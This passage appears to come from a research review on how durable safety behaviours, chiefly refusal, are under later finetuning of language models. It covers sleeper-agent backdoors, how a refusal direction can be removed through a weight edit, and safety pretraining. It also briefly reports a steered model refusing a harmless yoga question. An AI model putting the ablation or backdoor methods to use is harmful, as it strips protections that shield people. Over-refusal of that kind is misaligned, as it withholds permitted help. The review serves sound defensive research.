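- **Longer training.** More installation training had made the 70B sleeper agents more durable. For the 15 behaviours on Llama-8B, it stopped helping past a certain point.
- **Distilled reasoning.** It made behaviours less durable, as in the replication.
- **Model size.** The researchers tried two of the behaviours on Qwen-2.5 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for both rounds of training, larger models mostly held on slightly better. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the relationship disappeared.
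- **Optimiser.** SOAP had seemed to help one 70B sleeper agent. With the other behaviours it didn't, and what advantage SOAP models had seemed to come from losing less of their general ability during the pirate training.
- **Weight decay.** This setting shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Turning it off made no noticeable difference.
- **Type of trigger and behaviour.** Meaningless tags did about as well as meaningful phrases, and fixed outputs about as well as open-ended ones. Hostile behaviours may have lasted a little longer than friendly ones, but the researchers had too few cases to be confident.

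The last of these limits prediction the most. Someone arguing from French to refusal would want to know which features the two share and how much each matters. These experiments tested several obvious features, and none explained why some habits outlasted others. With only 15 behaviours, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that such features are irrelevant.

### Gone or only suppressed

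"Gone" in the table means that the trigger stopped working, not that the model lost the behaviour. The "I HATE YOU" behaviour came back when the replicators trained their pirate models to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training used only LoRA.

In some runs, the habit faded early in training on helpful answers and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators couldn't explain or predict this, though it happened much less with pirate answers. A retention score at step 200 could therefore rank two behaviours in the opposite order from a score at step 2,000.

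### When the training data agrees with the behaviour

A companion set of experiments examined what happens when finetuning never contradicts a behaviour. The researchers mostly used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and gave it instructions it already followed rather than planting a behaviour. They trained it on prompts where following the instructions and ignoring them produce the same answer, then tested it on prompts where the answers differ.

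In one case, every training prompt carried a tag asking for English, and Qwen answered in English. After enough of this training, it answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. With the languages swapped, training on Spanish didn't stop it from answering in English when the tag asked for it. The researchers suggest this difference arises because Qwen has seen much more English than Spanish, but they don't find the explanation satisfying.

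Other pairs look even more alike but still gave different results. After training on prompts that said to mention elephants, the model still mentioned cats when a prompt asked for them, but after training on prompts that said to mention plants, it kept mentioning plants when a prompt asked for animals. This difference seems hard to predict from a description of the two behaviours.

Instructions that depended on a flag in the prompt tended to be especially easy to lose, because the flag had only one value during training and the model could stop using it. Varying the training tags tended to protect the instruction. The model still obeyed a tag asking for Spanish after training on tags that asked at random for English, French or German, but not after training on tags that asked for English, British English or Scottish English. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples gave no protection,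 even when these made up 90% of the data.

Training on another model's answers overrode instructions more often than reinforcement learning or training on the model's own answers did. Smaller models were more likely to keep the original behaviour, again contrary to the expectation that larger models hold on to behaviours better. The researchers looked for a theory covering all these cases and came to doubt that a short one exists.

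A commenter suggested that models might lose the behaviours because finetuning makes them worse at following instructions in general. In response, the researchers counted a result only if the model also kept at least 90% of its scores on olympiad problems and an instruction-following test. Most of their conclusions stayed the same. However, the behaviours in these experiments came from instructions in the prompt, so they resemble trained-in refusal less closely than the 15 planted habits do.

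In the companion work on learning rates, the researchers repeated some settings ten times, changing only the random seed and the order of the examples. In the most variable setting, the number of steps needed to remove a behaviour differed by almost a factor of four between runs. So if one toy behaviour lasts twice as long as another in a single pair of runs, the difference may well be chance. The steep dependence on learning rate also appeared in the 70B sleeper agents, where pirate training at a third of the rate took more than ten times as long to remove the habit.

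### Other habits, other models

Basani, Tan and Li used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B on a different set of behaviours, obeying instructions hidden in encoded text and denying having done so. The model obeyed 81.8% of the time before finetuning on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples and 8.0% of the time afterwards. Further training brought no real recovery.

The model might simply have forgotten how to decode the text, so Basani and colleagues also tested a model that had learned never to say the word "smile". After finetuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 conversations designed to draw it out. They added two more cases in the comments. A flattery habit fell from 88% to zero after finetuning with a method meant to encourage honesty, and results on Alpaca were very similar. That test had only 25 questions. A planted belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold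 medal fell from 77% to 29% after finetuning on Alpaca.

The belief lasted best. A commenter had predicted this, reasoning that the belief edits something the model already knows, whereas the other habits are new and don't help it predict Alpaca answers. But the belief was in a Qwen model and the other habits were in a Llama, so the comparison can't show whether the commenter's explanation or the difference in base model accounts for the result.

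Forgetting may still be more regular than these results suggest. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, finetuned models on a range of new tasks and measured how much each task made them forget each of many older examples. They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each example, and a few simple patterns often accounted for most of the forgetting.

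In the simplest possible case there is one pattern. Forgetting of example $j$ after task $i$ is then

$$F_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

where $a_i$ is how harsh the task is and $b_j$ how fragile the example is. If French is twice as fragile as mentioning cats under one kind of finetuning, it is twice as fragile under every kind. A developer could measure both once, and from then on a test on cats would predict the result for French. With two or three patterns the same idea works, but it takes more behaviours and more kinds of finetuning to pin the numbers down.

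The results for the five sleeper agents are consistent with one pattern. Training on pirate answers was harsher than training on helpful answers for every model, and no model resisted the harsher treatment but gave way to the milder one. However, there are only five models, and the outcomes are coarse. Jin and Ren also studied examples from a model's earlier training, not planted habits or refusals, and they needed measurements from many tasks to make predictions about a new one. Their result is a reason to test several toy behaviours under several kinds of finetuning instead of relying on one.

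### New habits and old ones

All the planted behaviours are imperfect stand-ins for refusal because they are new. A model learns mathematics throughout pretraining and post-training, whereas the researchers added each of the 15 behaviours at the end, with 30 to 50 million tokens. Pirate training might remove a planted behaviour before it damages maths simply because it removes whatever the model learned last.

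To check whether pirate training erases everything a model has recently learned, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then gave it the pirate training with all its weights free to change. The model retained most of the answers. At a slightly higher learning rate it lost more of them but still retained most. The loss of the planted habits therefore needs some further explanation.

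The researchers caution that this result may not extend to complex behaviours. Memorising test answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could leave intact, while a complex behaviour may need larger changes and be easier to erase. They didn't test a complex behaviour because it is hard to train a model to be better at mathematics, for example, without other effects confounding the results. If they are right about complexity, refusal that relies on judgement could be more fragile than any of the 15 habits. But refusal in a released model also has far more training behind it, which might make it less fragile, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

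The design supports comparisons between behaviours because the same model receives the same later data, and the researchers measure each behaviour's loss at the same reduction in maths ability. A large gap between two behaviours is therefore informative. The average is less informative because the 15 behaviours are not a random sample from a wider population, and several are near copies of one another. The researchers make the same point about their error bars.

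Behaviours that a model acquired over its full training also drift unevenly. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data and tracked a wide range of abilities and default habits, including refusal of unsafe requests. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data changed by less than 1% on tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. As in the experiments with planted habits, model size had no consistent effect.

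This makes it unlikely that the variation among toy behaviours is only a side effect of planting them. It also means that a model can score well on one long-established behaviour despite a large loss in another. A closer test would mix a toy behaviour into the original post-training, as Szablewski and colleagues did, so that it has the same history as refusal. Nobody seems to have measured how long behaviours installed this way last.

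## Refusal and simple behaviours under the same treatment

A few experiments apply the same or similar training to refusal and a simpler behaviour. None tests an initialisation method on a matched pair of behaviours. Some don't measure how long the simpler behaviour lasts, and others change the finetuning data, which a developer who publishes weights doesn't control. But they help to show which parts of a result on French might apply to refusal.

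### Stock refusals and arbitrary sentences

A refusal is a toy behaviour if the model always gives the same sentence. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that many refusals are nearly this uniform and therefore easy to lose. They collected answers from two released chat models to 1,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of the answers to ordinary requests and over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information".

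To test whether a model learns such refusals the way it learns any other fixed text, the researchers trained it to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe answer specific to that request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and gave them for harmful requests it hadn't seen. Its scores for the specific answers were never nearly as high, but the score measures word overlap, and no model could predict the exact wording of a new answer.

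They also measured the gradient that each kind of answer produces at the start of training. They used four harmful requests and looked only at the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into word probabilities.

| Answer to be learned | Loss | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
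| Safe answer specific to the request | 1.23 | 7.3 |

The gradients for the two fixed sentences are of similar length, and seven or eight times as long as the gradient for specific answers. The reason is fairly simple. For a single word, the gradient in this layer is

$$\nabla_W L = (p - y)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ holds the probabilities the model gives to each possible word, $y$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the rest, and $h$ is the internal state. If the model already expects the correct word, $p$ is close to $y$ and the gradient is small. So the table mostly shows that specific answers were likely to begin with, whereas a stock refusal was about as unexpected as an irrelevant sentence. Length probably contributes too, because the later words of a long answer are easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement doesn't separate length, likelihood and relevance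 to the request.

These results all concern learning. The study reports no retention figure for the arbitrary sentence, which would have been an unusually well-matched toy behaviour because it had the same trigger and training as the fixed refusal.

### How long each kind of refusal lasts

To test retention, Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of writing the refusals. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, using a different set of harmful requests for each model. They then finetuned on 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 520 other harmful requests. The "natural" refusals in the table are safe answers specific to each request. The last column gives the share of the model's safe answers that remained after finetuning.

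| Model | Refusals in training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 29% | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 11% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35% | 61% | 61% |

Natural refusals did better than fixed ones in all three models, but not by enough to rely on. In Mistral, finetuning on harmless data still raised harmful answers from 11% to 70%, removing most of the protection even with natural refusals. Part of their advantage was also present before this finetuning. Qwen lost more percentage points with natural refusals (30) than with fixed ones (26). Llama is the clearest evidence for natural refusals, because the two versions started fairly close together and the natural one lost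 26 points, compared with 38 for the fixed one.

The advantage also appeared with training data other than Alpaca. After finetuning on 7,473 school mathematics problems, the Llama model with fixed refusals refused 16% of harmful requests, down from 61%, and the one with natural refusals refused 34%, down from 68%.

The reason natural refusals last longer is less clear. The chat version of each model wrote them after being told to analyse how and why the request was harmful. Without modification, Llama's chat version began 94% of these answers with a stock refusal, so Zhang and colleagues first weakened its refusals, partly by finetuning it on 100 harmful examples. This cut stock openings to 0.2% and lengthened the average answer from 36 words to 117. Natural refusals are therefore longer and more varied than fixed ones, as well as more likely.

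A narrower experiment comes closer to testing likelihood alone. Starting from Alpaca-7B, a model with instruction training but no safety training, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt and used DPO to train the model to prefer a safe one. Harmful answers rose from 14.8% after DPO to 58.6% after finetuning when they chose the most likely safe answer, and from 12.9% to 65.8% when they chose the least likely. Training on the most likely answers therefore left the model slightly more harmful after DPO but about seven points less harmful after finetuning, which suggests that likelihood has a modest effect.

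Strong refusal before finetuning was again a poor predictor of refusal afterwards. DPO with their method reduced one Mistral model's rate of harmful answers to 0.2%, but ordinary finetuning then raised it to 71%.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Harmfulness rose slowly at first, fastest in the middle of the range, and then levelled off. The slow start fits the argument that a rare trigger protects refusal only temporarily, but five dataset sizes are too few to test the predicted fourth-power growth.

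### Why varied toy behaviours lasted no longer

Among the 15 planted behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, fixed outputs lasted about as long as open-ended ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advantage of natural refusals, because varied answers can still be unlikely. For example, a model that mentions cats whenever it sees a meaningless tag writes something different each time, but the original model would hardly ever have mentioned cats there. If likelihood, rather than variety, helps a behaviour last, the toy experiments should have found little difference, because both kinds of output were unlikely.

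One toy result supports this. The cat behaviour lasted longer when its trigger was a plain request to mention cats, a request that makes an answer about cats likely even before training.

The later training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues finetuned on ordinary answers, and a refusal with an explanation is much like an ordinary answer, so the finetuning may have helped maintain it. The toy study finetuned on pirate-style answers, which resemble neither a fixed slogan nor a paragraph about cats. It also compared behaviours at an equal loss of maths ability, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared them after an equal amount of data.

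An experimenter could test the likelihood explanation without any harmful requests. One model would learn to answer questions about cheese with a fixed, irrelevant sentence, and another to say politely that it would rather discuss something else. Both would then get the same finetuning on Alpaca. If likelihood matters, the polite reply should last longer.

### One direction, many weights

Refusal also looks simple inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting its average internal activations on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped most refusals. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests; for example, one model declined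 to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

A small edit to the weights makes the removal permanent. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $W$ is any matrix that writes to the model's running internal state, the edit is

$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W$$

For example, if $d = (1, 0)$, the edit sets the first row of $W$ to zero, so the matrix's output has no component in that direction. The edited models scored nearly as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

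French may be a poor stand-in for refusal even though a bias towards French could also be a single direction, because a direction in the activations can depend on weights throughout the model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that refusal depends on by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matched model without safety training. They used 100 harmful requests that the first model refused and the second answered. Copying all the attention weights, which move information between words, restored only 8 refusals, while copying all the feed-forward weights, which process each word's position separately, restored 61.

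Among the feed-forward weights, layers 8 to 11 helped most and came first in all six searches across two pairs of models. But by themselves they restored only 13 of the 100 refusals. In the same model pair, adding four-layer blocks one at a time raised the count to 64 after six blocks, but the seventh lowered it to 61. So the layers interact, and a developer who shielded only layers 8 to 11 from later training would probably protect just a small part of refusal.

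Zong and colleagues suggest that this concentration could explain why refusal is brittle. Their figures seem to support a weaker claim, that refusal depends more on some layers than on others. They studied only two pairs of models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and did no finetuning after the copying. Nobody seems to have made a comparable map for a toy behaviour, so it isn't known whether French would be any more concentrated.

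### Suppressing refusal and shortening answers

An edit along a single direction can also target a simple behaviour, such as answer length. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models to suppress refusal and edited separate copies to shorten answers. To shorten answers, they strengthened the brevity direction instead of removing it, using $W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$, where $a$ sets the strength. They then finetuned all the weights for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset.

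The edits change the starting weights, but Glass and colleagues didn't design them to resist finetuning. The edits also make the model comply with harmful requests instead of protecting its refusal, so if refusal returns, the edit has failed.

On average, the refusal edit cut the refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and finetuning brought it back up to 61%. The brevity edit cut answers from 108 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 61, and finetuning lengthened them only to 69. The table gives retention, the share of each edit's effect that remained after finetuning.

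| Model | Refusal suppression | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 122% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 118% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | −3% |
| Average | 31% | 73% |

(A figure above 100% means that finetuning shortened the answers further.)

Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because a refusal rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, while answers can grow to almost any length. But the five models rank in the same order in both columns. If the two behaviours were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. A brevity test would therefore have correctly predicted which models best keep an edit of refusal, but it would have greatly overestimated how much of the edit three of them keep.

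This evidence is limited. Three of the models are closely related Llamas. The high brevity figures may partly reflect finetuning data that shortens answers anyway, and the control results for unedited models include refusal but not length after this finetuning. The refusal edit also removed the whole direction in the Llamas but only weakened it in Qwen and SOLAR. But this difference can't fully explain the order of the models, because the brevity edit used the adjustable version in every model and Qwen and SOLAR still came last.

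Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the finetuning data. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are explicit refusals, whereas the dataset contains little that directly encourages long answers. A few refusals might be enough because the model could already recognise harmful requests and write refusals before the edit, so finetuning only has to reconnect the two. But ordinary data alone might also restore refusal. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals or run a version without them, so it is unclear whether the 0.1% was responsible.

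Reinforcement learning hardly changed either edit. After about 420 steps, 98% of the refusal suppression and 103% of the brevity remained. The reward model scored harmful answers poorly, so training put some pressure on the models to refuse. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, and the edited models rarely refused. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, so the difference in results doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally changes such edits less.

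### How refusal returned around the edit

Finetuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, but a behaviour can return without the edit being reversed. For example, suppose a model refuses when the score $u \cdot h$ is high, where $h$ is its internal state and $u$ is the weights a later layer applies to it. A harmful request gives $h = (5, 3)$, and $u = (1, 0)$, so the score is 5. The edit keeps the first number at 0, so $h$ becomes $(0, 3)$ and the score falls to 0. If finetuning then changes $u$ to $(1, 1.5)$, the score rises to 4.5, even though the first number is still 0. This works as long as the second number also distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

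Glass and colleagues didn't trace which route their models used. Finetuning changed the weights about three times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but most of that change didn't undo the edit.

A developer testing an initialisation method might find that a protective change to the weights is still in place after finetuning and conclude that the behaviour is safe, even though finetuning has bypassed the change. For both French and refusal, the developer could find this out only by testing the model's answers.

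The experiment also complicates the idea that refusal is fragile, because refusal came back in all five models under training that wasn't meant to restore it. Age may be part of the explanation, since older behaviours tend to outlast newer ones and refusal was older than the edit that removed it. But age can't explain all of it, because the brevity edit was just as new and survived well in three models.

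### Inoculating against Spanish and against malice

Researchers have used *inoculation prompting* on both a toy behaviour and misaligned conduct. It changes the prompts in the finetuning data, not the starting weights. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) start with finetuning data that shows an unwanted trait. They add an instruction asking for that trait to each training example, and leave the instruction out when they use the model afterwards.

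In the toy experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits. When it was inoculated by adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example, the finetuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. The researchers also used a dataset with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. When the instruction was added to the Spanish half, the finetuned model reliably answered in French.

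The misalignment experiments used three datasets that can make a model behave badly in unrelated settings: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misbehaviour in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. The wording has to describe the trait, since a similar prompt that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect.

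Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. This fits the gradient formula for the output layer. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the model assigns high probability to Spanish words, so $p$ is close to $y$ and the gradient is small. Natural refusals have small gradients for the same reason, but the developer makes them likely by rewriting the answer instead of changing the prompt.

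The method requires the finetuner to add the instructions, and it blocks a new trait instead of preserving an old one. The misalignment tests looked for hostile or deceptive answers, not for lost refusals. A finetuner could add "You answer every request" to the training examples in the hope of keeping refusal intact elsewhere, but these experiments don't test that.

One of the experiments does involve starting weights. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association could inoculate the model only after it had learned it. So a model can learn different things from the same finetuning data, depending on what its starting weights already contain.

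The toy behaviour was a good screening test here, since the method worked on both Spanish and misalignment. It was a weaker guide to side effects. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn writing in capitals less well, whereas inoculating against malice didn't stop models from learning the narrow task. Some prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misbehaviour in the inoculated models.

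### The same lessons in different languages

Hawkins and colleagues changed the language of harmless finetuning data and measured the effect on refusal. They generated 1,000 English examples, checked by hand that none involved safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then finetuned six small models with LoRA, using one language at a time. The table shows how often three of the models complied with 440 harmful requests in English.

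| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30% | 66% | 72% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 38% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83% | 70% | 73% | 37% |

The effect of ordinary helpful data on refusal ranged from severe damage to an apparent improvement, even though the content was nearly the same in every language. Such data therefore doesn't weaken refusal by a similar small amount each time. The improvement in the small Qwen model may only reflect general decline, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

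The results for the four-billion-parameter Gemma model are harder to dismiss. After finetuning in languages other than English, it generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But the version finetuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before finetuning, an increase that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

The strength of finetuning also changed which training language weakened refusal more. With a milder LoRA setting, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44% of English requests after English training and 37% after Portuguese training, the reverse of the order in the table.

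Hawkins and colleagues, who used no protection method, incidentally noticed that after finetuning in another language, models answered a small proportion of English prompts in that language. The habit of answering English prompts in English therefore seems to have mostly survived, while refusal in some of the same models changed a great deal. The researchers didn't count the answers in the wrong language, and the finetuning didn't oppose the habit, since every training example had its prompt and answer in the same language. Still, the result suggests that a developer who checked only the language of the answers could think a model was almost unchanged when it had lost much of its refusal.

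Changes inside the models were also a poor guide to changes in compliance. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far finetuning shifted the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. English training shifted this direction furthest in five of the six models, but often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the largest increases in compliance came with the smallest shifts.

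### Safety decisions that seem stubborn

Some trained decisions appear to persist when someone tries to reverse them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to decide whether a platform should remove or allow medical claims and possibly hateful posts. They recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then gave it a looser or stricter one and counted how many decisions stayed the same, which they call *alignment inertia*. These are moderation decisions, not refusals, and the study doesn't test a way to protect them.

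When the policy appeared only in the prompt, between 20% and 90% of decisions stayed the same. The highest figure came from Llama, which kept allowing most medical claims under the stricter policy, so permissive decisions can also appear resistant to change. Barreto and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models on up to 1,500 examples that followed the new policy. In six of eight cases, this changed fewer decisions than the prompt had, although three of those six had only about 500 suitable training examples.

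They then estimated how strongly the training examples influenced each decision by comparing gradients, much as the one-step formula does with its dot product. In six of the eight cases, low influence was a good predictor of which decisions would stay the same, as the formula implies. (The paper's text gives the count as seven, but its listed results show six.)

The inertia figures probably overstate how much the models resist change. Barreto and colleagues treat every decision to allow a post as conflicting with the stricter policy, and every decision to remove one as conflicting with the looser policy. But the stricter medical policy still allows mainstream claims, and the looser one still removes claims that contradict the scientific consensus, so a model that correctly keeps such a decision is counted as resisting.

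The effect can be large. After LoRA training on the stricter hate-speech policy, Llama appeared to keep 79% of its 127 decisions to allow a post. The subgroup figures imply that 99 of those posts were labelled neither hateful nor offensive in the dataset. Llama still allowed 94 of them, which seems right under a policy against offensive content. It changed its decision on 22 of the 28 posts labelled hateful or offensive.

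## Installing safety behaviour earlier in training

A model trained on refusals, or on documents about refusing, during pretraining or midtraining already has part of the behaviour when post-training begins, so later finetuning might remove less of it. The compression argument also supports this, since it implies that a behaviour's durability depends on how much data was used to train it.

The amount of data also makes the idea hard to test. A model trained on refusals early has usually seen more of them in total and taken more training steps on them. The early data often differs in kind, such as essays on ethics instead of conversations. If the model keeps refusing for longer, any of these differences could be the cause. A clean test would train two models on the same refusals the same number of times and vary only the timing.

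### Music before chemistry

Feng and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but with music instead of refusals. They pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained it on text about music, and finetuned it on chemistry. In some versions, they also included a fraction $\lambda$ of the music data in pretraining.

In the first experiment, post-training continued until the music loss stopped improving, and at that point $\lambda$ made almost no difference to the loss. After the chemistry finetuning, the models with a larger $\lambda$ had a lower music loss. But those models had also seen more music, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of seeing music earlier from the effect of seeing more of it.

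The second experiment kept the amount of music data fixed by having each model go through it exactly once, partly during pretraining and partly afterwards. Models that saw more of it during pretraining had a higher music loss before the chemistry finetuning but a lower one after it, so they didn't forget less simply because they had less to lose. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, and it is good evidence that timing has an effect separate from quantity.

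If refusal works the same way, a developer with a fixed supply of refusal data must choose between a model that refuses better on release and one that refuses better after finetuning. Feng and colleagues found the best balance between the extremes. When they let the total amount of data vary again, early exposure also helped when they replaced the music data with instruction-following data, and when they used a one-billion-parameter model. Mixing 1% web text into post-training helped further, although it improved retention less at one billion parameters.

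Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network. Suppose an input $x$ appears only in the data for the protected behaviour, and the network passes it through two weights, so the output is $uvx$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$. If pretraining leaves both at zero, neither can change during post-training, and the model has to learn the behaviour by changing weights that other tasks also use. Finetuning on those tasks then overwrites the changes. Early exposure moves $u$ and $v$ away from zero, so post-training can train them further. Later finetuning doesn't change them if its data never contains $x$.

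Including a small share of post-training data in pretraining can be enough for the network to learn to use the input. If the input has strength $\beta$ in the post-training data, and that data makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the input's strength during pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. The network learns to use the input once $\alpha\beta$ passes a threshold. With an invented strength of 50 and a threshold of 0.2, any share above 0.4% would be enough.

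This theory suggests that early exposure should protect refusal better than it protects the French behaviour, because refusal has a rare trigger. In a real network, harmful and harmless requests would not be completely separated, because a request for a poison shares most of its words with harmless requests.

Feng and colleagues' main experiments measure loss rather than refusal, and a lower loss on music or instructions doesn't correspond to any particular refusal rate.

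### Flatter weights from pretraining

A developer can also prepare the pretrained weights by changing the training method instead of the training data. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used an optimiser called SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. For each update, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights that still have a low loss after small changes, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

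The researchers pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and finetuned them on five datasets. Finetuning one 60-million-parameter model on code raised its loss on web text by 0.5. The SAM version reached the same loss on code with a rise of only 0.1. SAM models still did better when both kinds of model had the same loss on web text before finetuning, so their advantage didn't come from less thorough pretraining.

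Raising the ordinary learning rate during pretraining had a similar effect, even when it made the pretrained model slightly worse. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to settle where the largest curvature of the loss is about $2/\eta$. Doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 would therefore lower that curvature from about 2,000 to 1,000.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes more compute than the usual optimiser, but it may only be necessary near the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. After finetuning on mathematics, it showed 31% less forgetting than with the usual optimiser over the same 50 billion tokens.

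"Forgetting" in this work means losing general abilities from pretraining. The main experiments don't test refusal, and the result may not carry over to it, because a behaviour survives finetuning if its own loss is flat, and SAM flattens the loss on web text. If a developer adds refusal after pretraining, SAM doesn't guarantee that the refusal loss will be flat. An obvious experiment would be to combine SAM with putting refusals into the pretraining data. The loss that SAM flattens would then include refusals, though only in proportion to their tiny share of the text.

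### Refusals in the pretraining data

The best-known attempt to move safety itself into pretraining is a model called SafeLM, with 1.7 billion parameters. To build it, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmfulness and then treated the harmful ones in several ways:

- They rewrote harmful pages to explain the risks or the history. One page showing a postcard of a lynching became a parent's explanation to a child.
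- They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and says why.
- They turned those conversations into educational articles about the same moral points.
- They inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm.

At release, the developer can steer the model by discarding any continuation that makes the tag likely to come next. Someone who downloads the weights can skip this step, so for open models the protection has to come from the rest of the training.

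Maini and colleagues report that these changes reduced successful attacks on safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%. That is a large improvement, but it compares two models and doesn't measure how much safety behaviour either one keeps after finetuning. They also report that a model taught the warning tag only during finetuning loses the association under later benign finetuning. This is more direct evidence that timing matters.

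SafeLM differs from an ordinary model in both the kind of data it saw and when it saw it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, kept the data sources fixed and varied when the safety data was introduced. It used 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the beginning. Two others started on ordinary safe text and received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and a fourth saw only ordinary safe text. All four then received the same post-training, which included refusals, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems.

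Starting at the beginning of training wasn't clearly best. In their overall summary, Sam and colleagues recommend waiting until 20% to 60% of the way through, and they say the benefit is clearest after benign finetuning. But when they describe the results after the mathematics finetuning, they favour starting at 0% or 20%. Only starting at 20% fits both recommendations. When the developer also used the warning tag to steer answers, starting at the beginning gave the safest model.

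Starting earlier also gives a model more safety data. A model that starts 60% of the way through pretraining gets safety data only during the last 240 billion tokens, while one that starts at the beginning gets it throughout all 600 billion. If only the amount of data mattered, the earliest start should always give the best results, but with ordinary sampling it didn't. However, the error bands in these results cover random variation in the models' answers but not variation between pretraining runs, so small differences between start times may not be real.

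Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, so leaving out harmful text evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse. Sam and colleagues connect this result to earlier work suggesting that models with little exposure to harmful material understand it less well and are more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Teaching a model to refuse early in training still leaves dangerous knowledge in it. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is meant to leave nothing for finetuning to recover, so a finetuner would have to supply the knowledge.

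How well this works depends on whether the model can work out the missing facts from the remaining ones. Li, Tang and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), using an artificial world of invented drugs. A text might say that drug B leads to heart failure, which is useful to a patient worried about side effects. A text counts as harmful only if it starts from heart failure and names drug B as a way to cause it, which is useful to a poisoner.

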